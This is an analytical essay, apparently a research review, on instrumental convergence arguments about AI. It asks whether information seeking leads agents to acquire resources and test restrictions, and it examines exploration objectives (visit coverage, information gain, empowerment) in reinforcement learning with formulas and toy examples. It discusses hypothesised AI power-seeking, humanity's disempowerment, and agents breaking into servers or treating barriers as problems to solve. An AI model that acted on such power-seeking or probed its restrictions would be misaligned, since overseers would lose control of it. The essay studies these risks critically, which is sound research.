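# Information seeking and resource acquisition in instrumental convergence arguments

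## The instrumental convergence argument and the place of information in it

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, because those aims are useful for almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. A machine built to play chess and one built to make paperclips have different final goals, but both do better if they keep running, and both can use more computing power. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out the idea between 2007 and 2012. Both include gaining knowledge and gaining resources among the shared aims, but neither says much about whether one leads to the other.

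Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will*. He writes that attaining certain instrumental values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations, and he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Orthogonality alone would leave an observer with little idea of what a very intelligent machine might do. Convergence makes the machine somewhat more predictable, since the observer can guess at its intermediate aims without knowing its final one. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. The goal has nothing to do with people, but in many situations the machine would have reason to acquire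 unlimited physical resources and to eliminate threats to itself.

This is why the thesis matters so much in arguments about AI risk. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls it the core intuition behind concerns about power-seeking. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad finds that two premises of an argument by Joe Carlsmith draw on it. The first is that some misaligned AI systems will seek power over humans, which is plausible if power helps with almost any goal. The second is that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, which is plausible if all but a few useful goals give an agent a use for power.

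Thorstad also separates two claims in Bostrom's sentence. The first is that something would help with a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents would pursue it. The second is harder to establish because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity, and he thinks the leading defences of the thesis do not establish it. He writes about power, but the same distinctions apply to information, which may be useful to an agent that does not seek it or that stops after gathering a little.

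### Where information and resources stand in the lists

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) calls the shared aims "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Knowledge comes near the start of his list, but only knowledge of the system's own workings. When a system can rewrite its own software, a change can help or harm it over its whole future. In the text published the following year, Omohundro (2008) reasons that a system without a good model of itself will therefore be strongly motivated to create one through learning and study. The list continues with clear goals, rational behaviour, protection of the utility function (the system's numerical ranking of outcomes) and self-protection, and ends with resources. In his talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) names these resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and explains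 that having more of them helps with almost all goals.

An earlier talk, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), lists four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. Exploration appears under two of them. Omohundro puts space exploration under acquisition, because space is where most of the matter and energy are. He puts exploring new ways of raising utility under creativity, from which he expects innovation and perhaps even music and poetry. His remarks on memory fall under efficiency. He says a memory's sole purpose is to help the system make better decisions later, so a rational system would compress or forget whatever is unlikely to help.

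Omohundro's later writing treats exploration as a means to resources, which is the reverse of the link at issue here. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argues that systems will prefer to get resources sooner, both to use them for longer and to get ahead of rivals, and that this gives rise to an "exploration drive" to search for more. He adds in the same passage that systems will be motivated to acquire information through "trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors". This ties information to crossing other people's barriers, but he does not derive the pursuit of resources from the motive to acquire information.

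Bostrom's list has five headings: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's present final goals), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. Information gets one sentence under cognitive enhancement, in his section 2.3. Better reasoning improves decisions, and for similar reasons agents "will tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information". A footnote gives the standard formal account. The value of information is the expected value of the best decision made with it, minus the expected value of the best decision made without it. For an unknown X with possible values x, actions a and utility U, this is

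$$\mathrm{VoI}(X)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U\mid a,x]\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[U\mid a].$$

Suppose an agent may open one of two boxes and knows that one of them holds £10, but does not know which. Choosing blind is worth £5 on average and choosing with knowledge is worth £10, so the knowledge is worth £5, even though it does not change the amount in either box. The knowledge is worth nothing to an agent that can open only the left-hand box, because it cannot affect what that agent chooses.

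Bostrom discusses resource acquisition separately, in section 2.5, and gives different reasons for it. He begins by noting that technology and resources both make physical construction easier. With mature technology, he argues, an agent could use matter and energy for almost any purpose, such as running its own mind faster and longer, creating new lives, or building backups and defences. Acquiring resources would also become much easier. Once an agent can build a self-replicating space probe, a single successful launch could start the colonisation of much of the observable universe, so even resources of marginal value might be worth collecting. None of these reasons depends on uncertainty, since an agent that knew everything relevant to its goal could still use more matter, though it would have no use for more information.

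Bostrom also limits the case for information. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire and uses storage and processing, so an agent may prefer to have less of it. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Some agents might have final goals that involve ignorance of certain facts, and others might benefit strategically from not knowing something. In the formal model discussed in the footnote, information never has negative value, but the model assumes that knowledge has no final value and that other agents cannot see into the agent's mind. Bostrom says such idealisations often fail in the real world. He makes an exception for an agent with fairly unbounded goals that could become the first superintelligence,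 which would place a very high value on improving its own cognition.

Bostrom writes that a well-advised agent may need little intelligence or knowledge of its own, and that it may be "indifferent to these resources". Calling knowledge a resource is harmless in ordinary English, but it is a small slip here. If knowledge counts as a resource, an agent that seeks knowledge seeks resources by definition, and it doesn't follow that the agent seeks energy, money or equipment. Those are resources in a stricter sense, things that can be used for many purposes and are depleted or occupied by use. The worry about AI systems taking over what people need is about resources of this kind.

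### The disputed inference

It is easy to come away from these lists with the impression that one item brings the other along with it. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Information helps with most final goals.
2. So capable agents will explore.
3. Exploring means extending one's reach.
4. So capable agents will gather resources and test the restrictions on them.

Step 1 is well supported. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) connects it to I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. The paper treats resource acquisition separately and claims only "some support" for convergence there.

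Step 2 is weaker than it looks. Good's theorem is about free information, but exploring takes time and resources. There are also other ways to learn, such as asking someone who knows. According to a comment on Nate Soares's post *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, exploration is worthwhile only if the environment is unpredictable to a suitable degree and the agent can remember what it finds and live long enough to make up for the resources it spent. A fleet of robots that pool their experience, or a system trained on large records of what humans have already tried, might need very little exploration of its own. Step 2 is still a reasonable default for an agent in a world it understands poorly.

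Step 3 is the one that needs a defence, partly because "exploring" can mean reaching new states, improving a model of the world or gaining control over it. If it means gaining control, step 3 is close to true by definition, but step 2 no longer follows from step 1, because the usefulness of information is a reason to learn and not yet a reason to control anything. If it means improving a model, step 2 follows well enough, but step 3 is often false. Astronomers worked out what stars are made of from the light that reached their telescopes, but gained no influence over any star. A chess program can learn from a million stored games without gaining access to anything new.

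Some learning does require access or equipment the agent lacks. An agent that wants to know what is on a locked server has to get in or persuade someone to tell it, and some physics experiments need an accelerator. So step 3 holds for some questions in some environments. Making it general requires a bridging premise that connects "the agent seeks information" to "the agent seeks resources". That premise could be that most of the information worth having is beyond the agent's present access, or that getting it takes equipment the agent does not yet control.

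An aim is convergent only if no alternative serves most goals better, so it isn't enough to show that access or equipment would help. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia entry on the thesis, illustrates the general point with a plane ticket. A $20,000 flight to San Francisco would get you there, but so would a $400 one. For many questions, the alternative to acquiring something new is to think harder about data one already has.

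Step 4 combines a conclusion about gathering resources with one about testing restrictions. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other, because an agent can buy electricity without testing any restriction, and it may gain nothing by trying a locked door.

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom makes this inference in the works above. Bostrom comes closest in a footnote about an agent whose final goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each test is worth less than the last, but the agent keeps testing, and acquiring resources to test with, as long as no other action has higher expected utility. Here the wish to remove doubt leads to accumulation because Bostrom stipulates that acquisition has no relevant downside for the agent and because every test uses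 resources. Neither condition follows from wanting to know. On restrictions, Omohundro says that an intelligent system will treat barriers as "problems to solve", but he means barriers that stop it from improving itself.

The inference comes from informal readings of the lists. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* shows how such a reading can start. Its summary of Omohundro's creativity drive has the AI acquiring more computing power for "raw searching ability", but Omohundro does not mention computing power when he describes that drive in his 2007 talk. The added step is sensible, since searching for ideas takes computation, but the summary presents a premise about what search requires as part of the drive itself. Arbital, by contrast, lists learning about the world, scientific investigation and an "exploration" phase separately from acquiring matter and energy.

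### Information as a means and as an end

So far the agent has wanted information as a means to something else, but people often imagine an agent that is curious. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares distinguishes three senses of curiosity: something people enjoy and value for its own sake, a drive that evolution used to produce useful behaviour, and the useful behaviour itself, such as noticing a surprise and investigating until one can explain it. An AI that achieves difficult things will probably need the behaviour, but it need not value curiosity as an end, because there are other ways to produce the same behaviour.

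*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how a mind could investigate strange things without enjoying it. The mind could estimate how often odd things turn out to matter for unforeseen reasons, and set aside some time to investigate them. It would always look into a strange squawking in the bathroom, but would examine a discoloured patch of ground only when doing so took little effort. The supplement calls this arrangement the most likely one for a superintelligence, though not certain, and allows that language models may end up with instrumental strategies mixed into their final values, as humans did. One commenter under Soares's post expects curiosity drives by default, because they are such an effective addition to the reward signal while a system is learning. An agent with curiosity as a final goal is therefore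 a real possibility, even though the convergence thesis gives no reason to expect one.

The inference has a version for each kind of agent. When information is a means, all four steps are needed, and the agent has reason to stop exploring once the next fact is not worth the resources needed to learn it. The supplement's example is an agent that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and commands a billion galaxies. It might use up one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then stop exploring and make the best one for ever. A galaxy is a lot to use for research, but the other galaxies go to cheesecake, and the agent would have wanted them even if it had known the recipe from the start. The instrumental version faces this difficulty in general. An agent with an open-ended goal already has Bostrom's direct reasons to acquire resources, so the fact that it gathers both information and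 resources is not evidence that one pursuit led to the other. Information seeking can add a reason to acquire resources only where the direct reasons are weak, for instance when the goal is modest and the agent already has what it needs to achieve it.

When information is the final goal, steps 1 and 2 are unnecessary, since the agent is assumed to explore. A fact can be worth having even if it affects no other decision, so there may also be no point at which the agent has reason to stop exploring. Step 3 is no more secure than before, because a curious agent might be content with a library. But a shorter argument now avoids step 3. If learning more keeps requiring more resources, then resources are useful to this agent as they are for almost any open-ended goal, such as calculating the digits of pi in Bostrom's example.

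## What exploration objectives reward: coverage, learning and control

Whether exploring increases what an agent can do depends on what "exploring" means, and reinforcement learning researchers have had to define it precisely. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. When a task gives little or no reward, designers often use an intrinsic reward, which depends on the agent's own experience rather than its success at the task. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 intrinsic rewards and sorts them into three families. Curiosity objectives use the predictions of an internal model, entropy objectives use the distribution of states the agent has visited, and competency objectives use the relationship between the agent's choices and their outcomes. Some algorithms combine these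 families.

The three families correspond roughly to learning, coverage and control. These plainer names are safer because "entropy" and "curiosity" can mislead. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. An entropy objective rewards an agent for spreading out its visits, whereas a learning objective rewards it for making its beliefs less spread out. The curiosity family includes rewards for learning and rewards for making wrong predictions, which can lead to very different behavior.

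An agent that maximises one of these quantities and nothing else seeks it for its own sake. Designers usually want exploration as a way to gather data for later tasks or to help the agent find a reward that is hard to reach, and they may add the same quantity to the task's reward as an intrinsic reward.

In all three objectives, a state $s$ describes the agent and its surroundings at one moment, $a$ is an action, and a policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$. The entropy of an uncertain quantity $X$, in bits, is $H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$. Eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3 bits, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

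### Coverage

The simplest way to reward coverage is to count visits and pay more for rare ones. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, give a standard example in which the agent assigns each state $x$ the value

$$V(x)=\max_a\Big[\hat R(x,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V(x')]+\beta\,N(x,a)^{-1/2}\Big].$$

Here $\hat R(x,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the task reward for taking action $a$ in state $x$, and $x'$ is the next state. The expectation uses $\hat P$, the agent's estimate of the transition probabilities, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The last term is the exploration bonus, where $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state and $\beta$ scales the bonus. The bonus is $\beta$ when the count is 1, $\beta/2$ when it is 4 and $\beta/10$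 when it is 100.

In this equation, coverage is a means to earning reward. The agent's uncertainty about rewards and transitions shrinks with the inverse square root of the visit count, so the bonus is largest where the estimates are least certain. If a designer removes the estimated reward $\hat R$, the agent seeks rare visits for their own sake.

Plain counts fail in large environments because the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice. Bellemare and colleagues replace the count with a pseudo-count, which they derive from a density model, a model that gives each state a probability based on the states seen so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a state before the agent sees it once more, and $\rho'$ the probability afterwards. If these behaved like ordinary frequencies, then $\rho=\hat N/\hat n$ and $\rho'=(\hat N+1)/(\hat n+1)$, where $\hat N$ is the pseudo-count and $\hat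 n$ the total. Solving the two equations gives

$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

If observing a state once raises the model's probability for that state from 0.01 to 0.02, the pseudo-count is 0.98, equivalent to about one previous visit. If the probability rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99.

Another way to reward coverage is to score the whole pattern of visits. Let $d^\pi(s)$ be the share of its time that an agent following policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. The objective is the entropy of that distribution,

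$$H(d^\pi)=-\sum_s d^\pi(s)\log_2 d^\pi(s).$$

*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) uses the agent's long-run distribution. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) instead defines a separate distribution over states and actions for each step of a fixed-length task. The entropy over $k$ states is at most $\log_2 k$, which the agent reaches by dividing its time evenly among them.

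Visit entropy depends on the whole distribution of visits, so an algorithm has to turn the objective into rewards for individual states. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) does this in rounds. In each round, the algorithm estimates how often its current mixture of policies visits each state, and rewards each state according to how much the objective would rise if the mixture spent slightly more time there. It then finds a policy that does well on those rewards and adds it to the mixture with a small weight. When the objective is entropy, the reward for a state is $-\log d(s)$ apart from constants, where $d(s)$ is the estimated share of time spent in state $s$, so the least visited states get the largest rewards.

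A count bonus shrinks each time the agent revisits a place, but a reward for visit entropy does not. An agent that has walked through the same eight rooms a million times still scores 3 bits if it visits them equally often. Neither reward requires the agent to learn anything. Keller and colleagues note that entropy objectives encourage broad coverage even where the agent can already predict what will happen.

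### Learning

To reward learning, a designer has to represent what the agent believes. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis on idealised learning agents, represents these beliefs using a set of hypotheses about the environment. The agent gives each hypothesis $\nu$ a probability $w(\nu)$, and each hypothesis gives the next observation $e$ a probability $\nu(e)$. The agent's prediction is the weighted average $\xi(e)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(e)$. After observing $e$, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its belief to $w(\nu\mid e)=w(\nu)\,\nu(e)/\xi(e)$.

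Information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the beliefs after the observation and the beliefs before it:

$$\mathrm{IG}(e)=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid e)\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid e)}{w(\nu)}.$$

The agent does not know in advance what it will observe, so it ranks actions by the expected gain. The predictions $\nu(e)$ and $\xi(e)$ depend on the action it is considering. Averaging over observations gives

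$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG}]=\sum_e \xi(e)\,\mathrm{IG}(e)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi).$$

The two expressions are equal because Bayes' rule makes the ratio of new belief to old, $w(\nu\mid e)/w(\nu)$, equal to $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$. The right-hand expression shows that an action is more informative when the hypotheses the agent takes seriously disagree more about what will follow. If they all make the same prediction, taking the action cannot help the agent learn which of them is true.

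Aslanides starts from a slightly different quantity, the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. On average this equals the divergence, but the two can differ for a single observation. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a machine works, and a test result leaves it 50% sure. The entropy of its beliefs has risen from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so by that measure it has lost information. But its beliefs have changed a good deal, so their divergence from the old ones is 0.74 bits.

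Aslanides describes agents that use information gain in each of the two ways. A knowledge-seeking agent has the fall in entropy as its utility function, so it values information for its own sake. The total it gains about a fixed unknown cannot, on average, exceed its initial uncertainty. Another agent, BayesExp, usually pursues ordinary reward, but it temporarily follows the knowledge-seeking policy when the information it expects to gain over a set period exceeds a threshold.

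### Why prediction error is only a proxy for learning

Computing information gain requires tracking beliefs over every hypothesis, which is often impractical with a complex model. Rewarding an agent when its model predicts badly is much easier. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes how the field began with rewards for surprising observations, moved to rewards for reducing error, and later formalised the idea in several ways, including expected information gain.

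In the notation above, the surprise of an observation is $-\log_2\xi(e)$, which is large when the agent thought the observation unlikely. Its expected value is the entropy of the agent's prediction, and this splits into two parts:

$$H(\xi)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)+\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,H(\nu).$$

The KL sum is the expected information gain. The other sum is noise, the unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. An agent that maximises prediction error is rewarded for both. If every hypothesis is deterministic, the noise is zero and maximising prediction error is the same as maximising information gain, which is why surprise works as a guide to learning in environments without randomness. Aslanides points out that in a noisy environment, a rich enough source of random observations can yield more reward than the rest of the world put together,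 and the agent gets "hooked on noise".

Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television showing static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one the agent switches on with a remote control. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) builds the problem into a grid world where some cells show 200 new random bits on every visit, so training cannot reduce the error there below a fixed level.

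One fix is to reward learning progress, which Bellemare and colleagues write as $e_n(A)-e_{n+1}(A)$. Here $e_n(A)$ is the model's error on an event $A$, and $e_{n+1}(A)$ is its error on the same event after one more piece of information. For pure noise, the two errors are equal on average, so the expected reward is zero. Learning progress is still only a proxy for information gain, because it depends on the model doing the learning. A network too small to represent a pattern makes no progress on it, however regular the pattern is. Learning progress is also difficult to compute in practice because the model must be tested again on transitions it has already seen, as *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) explains. The prediction errors of an in-context learner, a model that adapts to the data in its input, generally do not provide such a test.

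### Control

Empowerment treats the agent's actions as messages sent through the environment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as a channel capacity, a term from communication theory for the most information that a channel can reliably carry. With outcomes measured as states, the empowerment of state $s$ is

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)=\max_{p(a)}\big[H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s)\big].$$

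$A$ is the agent's action in state $s$, and $S'$ is the state that follows. The mutual information $I(A;S'\mid s)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next state. It equals $H(S'\mid s)$, which measures how varied the outcomes are, minus $H(S'\mid A,s)$, which measures how unpredictable they remain once the agent has chosen. It is therefore high when the agent has many possible outcomes and can reliably select among them. To look further ahead, a designer replaces the single action with a sequence of $n$ actions and takes $S'$ to be the state after the last one.

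Empowerment can depend on the length of the action sequence. In a small environment from Belikov (2026), *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent makes two yes-or-no choices, and the final state shows only whether they differed. Neither choice has a measurable effect one step later, but together they determine the final state, so the agent has 1 bit of two-step empowerment.

The maximum in the formula is taken over $p(a)$, the probabilities with which an agent might choose its actions. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) explains that without this maximum, duplicate actions would distort the score. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 actions have one effect and the last action has another. An agent choosing uniformly at random would convey only about 0.08 bits through its actions. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it could choose that last action half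 the time.

Empowerment measures what the agent could do. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, stress that the agent need not carry out any of the action sequences that enter the calculation, and that variety due to chance adds nothing. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, separate this "potential" empowerment from "effective" empowerment, which measures the control that a particular policy actually exercises:

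$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s_0)=I^{\pi}(Z;S_+\mid s_0),\qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0)=\max_\pi \mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s_0).$$

$Z$ is a randomly drawn label that selects which skill the policy performs, and $s_0$ is the starting state. $S_+$ is the state $t$ steps later, where $t$ is random and has probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, so nearer states get more weight. Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference between potential and effective empowerment with a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. A robot that maximises potential empowerment goes to the top and stays there, because most routes are open to it from there. A robot that maximises effective empowerment goes down by a different route for each skill.

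Information gain and empowerment are both measured in bits, but information gain is how much the agent learns about the world, while empowerment is how much an observer could learn about the agent's choice from its outcome. An agent that already knows everything about its surroundings has no information to gain but may still be highly empowered. Empowerment is meant to identify good states once the agent knows what its actions do nearby, and Salge and colleagues say that it "is not designed to *explore* the environment".

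### Three sites and a screen

A small example separates the objectives. An agent may visit one of three sites, and it maximises one objective and nothing else.

- **The walkway.** A moving walkway carries the agent through 8 rooms, spending the same time in each. The agent knows all the rooms already, and nothing it does alters the ride.
- **The box.** A glass box holds a fair coin that someone has already tossed. The agent sees which side is up when it arrives, and it can do nothing to the coin.
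- **The console.** A console has 4 buttons. Each lights a different lamp and turns the others off, and the agent knows which button lights which lamp.

An agent that maximises visit entropy takes the walkway. Visiting the eight rooms equally often gives $\log_2 8=3$ bits. Pressing all the console's buttons equally often gives $\log_2 4=2$ bits. The box gives 0 bits because the agent stands in one place and the coin never changes.

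The agent can learn only at the box, because it can already predict everything that will happen at the other sites. It initially assigns probability ½ to heads and ½ to tails, and one look makes it certain, so it gains 1 bit of information.

An empowerment maximiser goes to the console, where it scores 2 bits because its choice of button determines which of four lamps is lit. The walkway scores 0 because every action there leads to the same next room. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) gives this condition, with "state" in place of "room", as the case of zero empowerment. The box also scores 0. Once at the console, the agent has no reason to press anything, since its score depends only on what the buttons could do.

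The box scores 0 for control partly because the agent cannot choose whether to see the coin. Salge and colleagues measure empowerment at the agent's sensors. By that measure, an agent that could choose whether to look would have 1 bit of empowerment, because its choice would determine whether it saw a coin, even though it would have no more influence over the coin than before.

We can now add a screen that shows one of 16 patterns at every step. The agent knows that the patterns are random and equally likely, and it cannot affect them. The table gives the best score available at each site, in bits.

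| Site | Coverage | Information gain | Empowerment | Prediction error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walkway | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Box | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, on the first look only |
| Console | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Screen | 0, or 4 if patterns count as states | 0 | 0 | 4 at every step |

Prediction error and information gain give the same scores at the three original sites, so testing an agent only there would not reveal the problem with prediction error. At the screen, however, an error-maximising agent receives a reward of $\log_2 16=4$ bits per step forever, although it learns nothing about how the screen works.

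The designer's definition of a state determines whether the screen attracts an agent that maximises coverage. If a state is only the agent's position, the screen scores 0 bits. If it includes the pattern on the screen, the agent visits 16 states evenly without moving and scores 4 bits, more than the walkway's 3. A count bonus would fall to about a tenth of its starting value after 1,600 steps, when the agent would have seen each pattern about 100 times. But with the 200 random bits of the *Curiosity-Critic* cells, patterns would almost never repeat, so the bonus would not fade.

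An agent rewarded for information gain avoids the screen only because the unknown is fixed. Its hypotheses are about how the screen works, which it already knows. If a designer treated each new pattern as a separate unknown, the agent would gain 4 bits from reading each one. Likewise, it would gain 1 bit from each look in the box if someone tossed the coin again between looks and the agent counted each toss as a new question.

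Empowerment has a different weakness, in that it rewards control whether or not the control is useful. An agent that could switch the screen on or off would have 1 bit of control over it, and the random patterns would add nothing. But a console with 1,000 buttons and 1,000 useless lamps would score almost 10 bits. Belikov warns that an agent driven by empowerment can get stuck on a switch with many settings, much as one driven by prediction error can get stuck in front of noise.

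### Where the objectives overlap

Coverage and learning overlap because familiar states usually have little left to teach. Bellemare and colleagues prove a version of this for the density models behind their pseudo-counts. If every model in the agent's mixture raises the probability of a state after seeing it, or at least does not lower it, then

$$\mathrm{IG}_n(x)\;\le\;\mathrm{PG}_n(x)\;\le\;\hat N_n(x)^{-1},$$

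where $n$ is the number of observations so far and $\mathrm{PG}_n(x)=\log\rho'_n(x)-\log\rho_n(x)$ is the prediction gain, the rise in the log-probability of $x$ after one more sighting. With a pseudo-count of 100, another look at the state can yield at most 0.01 natural units of information, or about 0.014 bits.

The bound applies in one direction only. An agent may have nothing to learn from a state with a low ordinary visit count, such as a walkway room it already knows from a map. The bound also concerns a model of which states occur, not of what actions do. Bellemare and colleagues conclude from it that a bonus proportional to immediate information gain explores too little to guarantee near-optimal performance on a task. A designer who wants exploration as a means to good performance therefore has some reason to reward more visits than learning alone would justify.

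Coverage and control overlap most closely when the environment is deterministic. Each action then has exactly one outcome, so $H(S'\mid A,s)=0$ and the formula for empowerment reduces to the largest possible value of $H(S'\mid s)$. Entropy is largest when the agent could bring about each reachable outcome with equal probability. Salge and colleagues therefore obtain

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\log_2|\mathcal{S}_A|,$$

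where $|\mathcal{S}_A|$ is the number of distinct states that the available actions can reach. In their maze, an agent can move in four directions or stay put, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. In the open it can reach 5 squares in one step, for 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach 3, for 1.58 bits, and at the end of a corridor only 2, for 1 bit. Each doubling of the reachable states adds 1 bit.

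In such a world, an agent that can reach more states can also cover more of them. If someone unlocks a room in the maze, agents close enough to enter it gain empowerment, and an agent that maximises coverage has more squares to visit. The two objectives can still lead to different behaviour, because coverage depends on the states visited over time, while empowerment depends on the alternatives open at one time. The walkway scores 3 bits for coverage because the agent passes through 8 rooms, but 0 for empowerment because the agent has only one possible location at any given future moment.

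Randomness further weakens the connection between coverage and control. If a fault in the console makes every press light a random lamp, all 4 lamps still come on equally often, so coverage stays at 2 bits. But the agent no longer controls which lamp is lit, so its empowerment falls to 0.

Learning and control overlap when the agent does not yet know what its actions do. Suppose the console works properly again but the agent does not know which button lights which lamp. There are 24 possible arrangements, so it has $\log_2 24\approx4.58$ bits to learn. The first press of a new button yields 2 bits, the second 1.58 and the third 1, and the fourth yields nothing because only one lamp is left. A knowledge-seeking agent now prefers the console to the box. Its objective rewards only learning the wiring, but that knowledge also lets it light whichever lamp it chooses.

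An empowerment maximiser may do worse here. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's estimate of it, which depends on its model of the world. When the agent averages over all 24 arrangements, each button is equally likely to light each lamp, so it estimates its empowerment at 0 bits and has no reason to visit the console. Learning could give the agent more control, but the empowerment formula does not by itself reward taking the time to learn.

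Ji and colleagues also examine whether more empowerment makes an agent better at whatever task comes next. They prove that in environments with finitely many states, and with tasks drawn so that no kind of reward is favoured over another, higher potential empowerment guarantees at least a certain ability to adapt. The guarantee fails in continuous environments, where an agent can be in a state with unlimited empowerment and still be almost unable to adapt to a new reward. It can also fail when some kinds of reward are likelier than others, because control over a thousand lamps is of little use to an agent whose next task is to open a door.

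### Why resources do not appear in the formulas

None of the three formulas contains a term for resources held. Coverage depends on visit counts or the distribution of visited states, information gain depends on beliefs and predictions, and empowerment depends on the probabilities that connect actions to later states. Energy, money or equipment can affect a score only by changing one of these quantities. Whether they do depends on the environment and on what the designer includes in the state.

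Suppose an agent's state includes a purse that holds between 0 and 7 coins. If the agent maximises visit entropy over the contents of the purse, it does best by holding each of the 8 amounts equally often, which gives 3 bits. An agent that fills its purse and keeps it full scores 0 in the long run. Coverage therefore gives the agent as much reason to spend as to earn. If the purse had no upper limit, each new highest total would be a new state, so the agent would have a reason to keep earning. It would have the same reason to keep walking down an endless corridor.

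For an agent that maximises information gain, a purse whose contents it already knows is worth nothing in itself.

Empowerment comes closest to rewarding the possession of resources. Salge and colleagues list money in a bank account among the things it can describe, alongside social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, explain the idea by saying that a person with many resources can do more than a poor one. That is usually true of people because they live in economies where money buys things. Empowerment gives money value only where having it changes what the agent's actions can bring about.

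This can happen in ways that have little to do with wealth. Suppose the coins buy nothing, but the agent can throw away as many as it likes in one step. With 7 coins it can end up with any of 8 amounts, which is 3 bits, and with 15 coins any of 16, which is 4 bits. The agent now has a reason to collect useless coins, but only because the designer counted them as part of the state.

Belikov gives empowerment a more familiar connection to resources by adding an energy level between 0 and 1 to the state, which every action lowers. Below a critical level, the agent's controls become noisy or some of its actions stop working, so $H(S'\mid A,s)$ rises or the range of outcomes shrinks, and empowerment falls. Certain places restore the energy. Belikov argues that an empowerment maximiser could then acquire a drive to avoid low-energy states and return regularly to recharge. This drive comes from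 the energy rules he adds to the environment, since the objective stays the same. Because the level cannot rise above 1, those rules give the agent no reason to store more than one full charge.

A similar addition can make resources matter for learning. If the box with the coin is behind a gate that takes one token to open, an agent whose goal is to learn how the coin landed has a reason to get one token but not a second.

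## The view that information and resources are both forms of power

A more general view is that information and resources are connected because both give an agent power. Someone who knows the combination of a safe can open it, and so can someone with a good enough drill. If agents with most final goals want power, they will tend to want both knowledge and equipment. On this view, an agent explores and gathers resources for the same reason, to gain power, even if exploring doesn't bring more resources within its reach.

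The philosopher Christian Tarsney makes the strongest case for this view in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, although his main question is whether power itself is a convergent goal. He describes resources, information and cognitive enhancement as "clearly ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals". He then defines power precisely enough to prove that agents with unknown goals tend to choose it, treating information as a means throughout.

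### Lotteries and random goals

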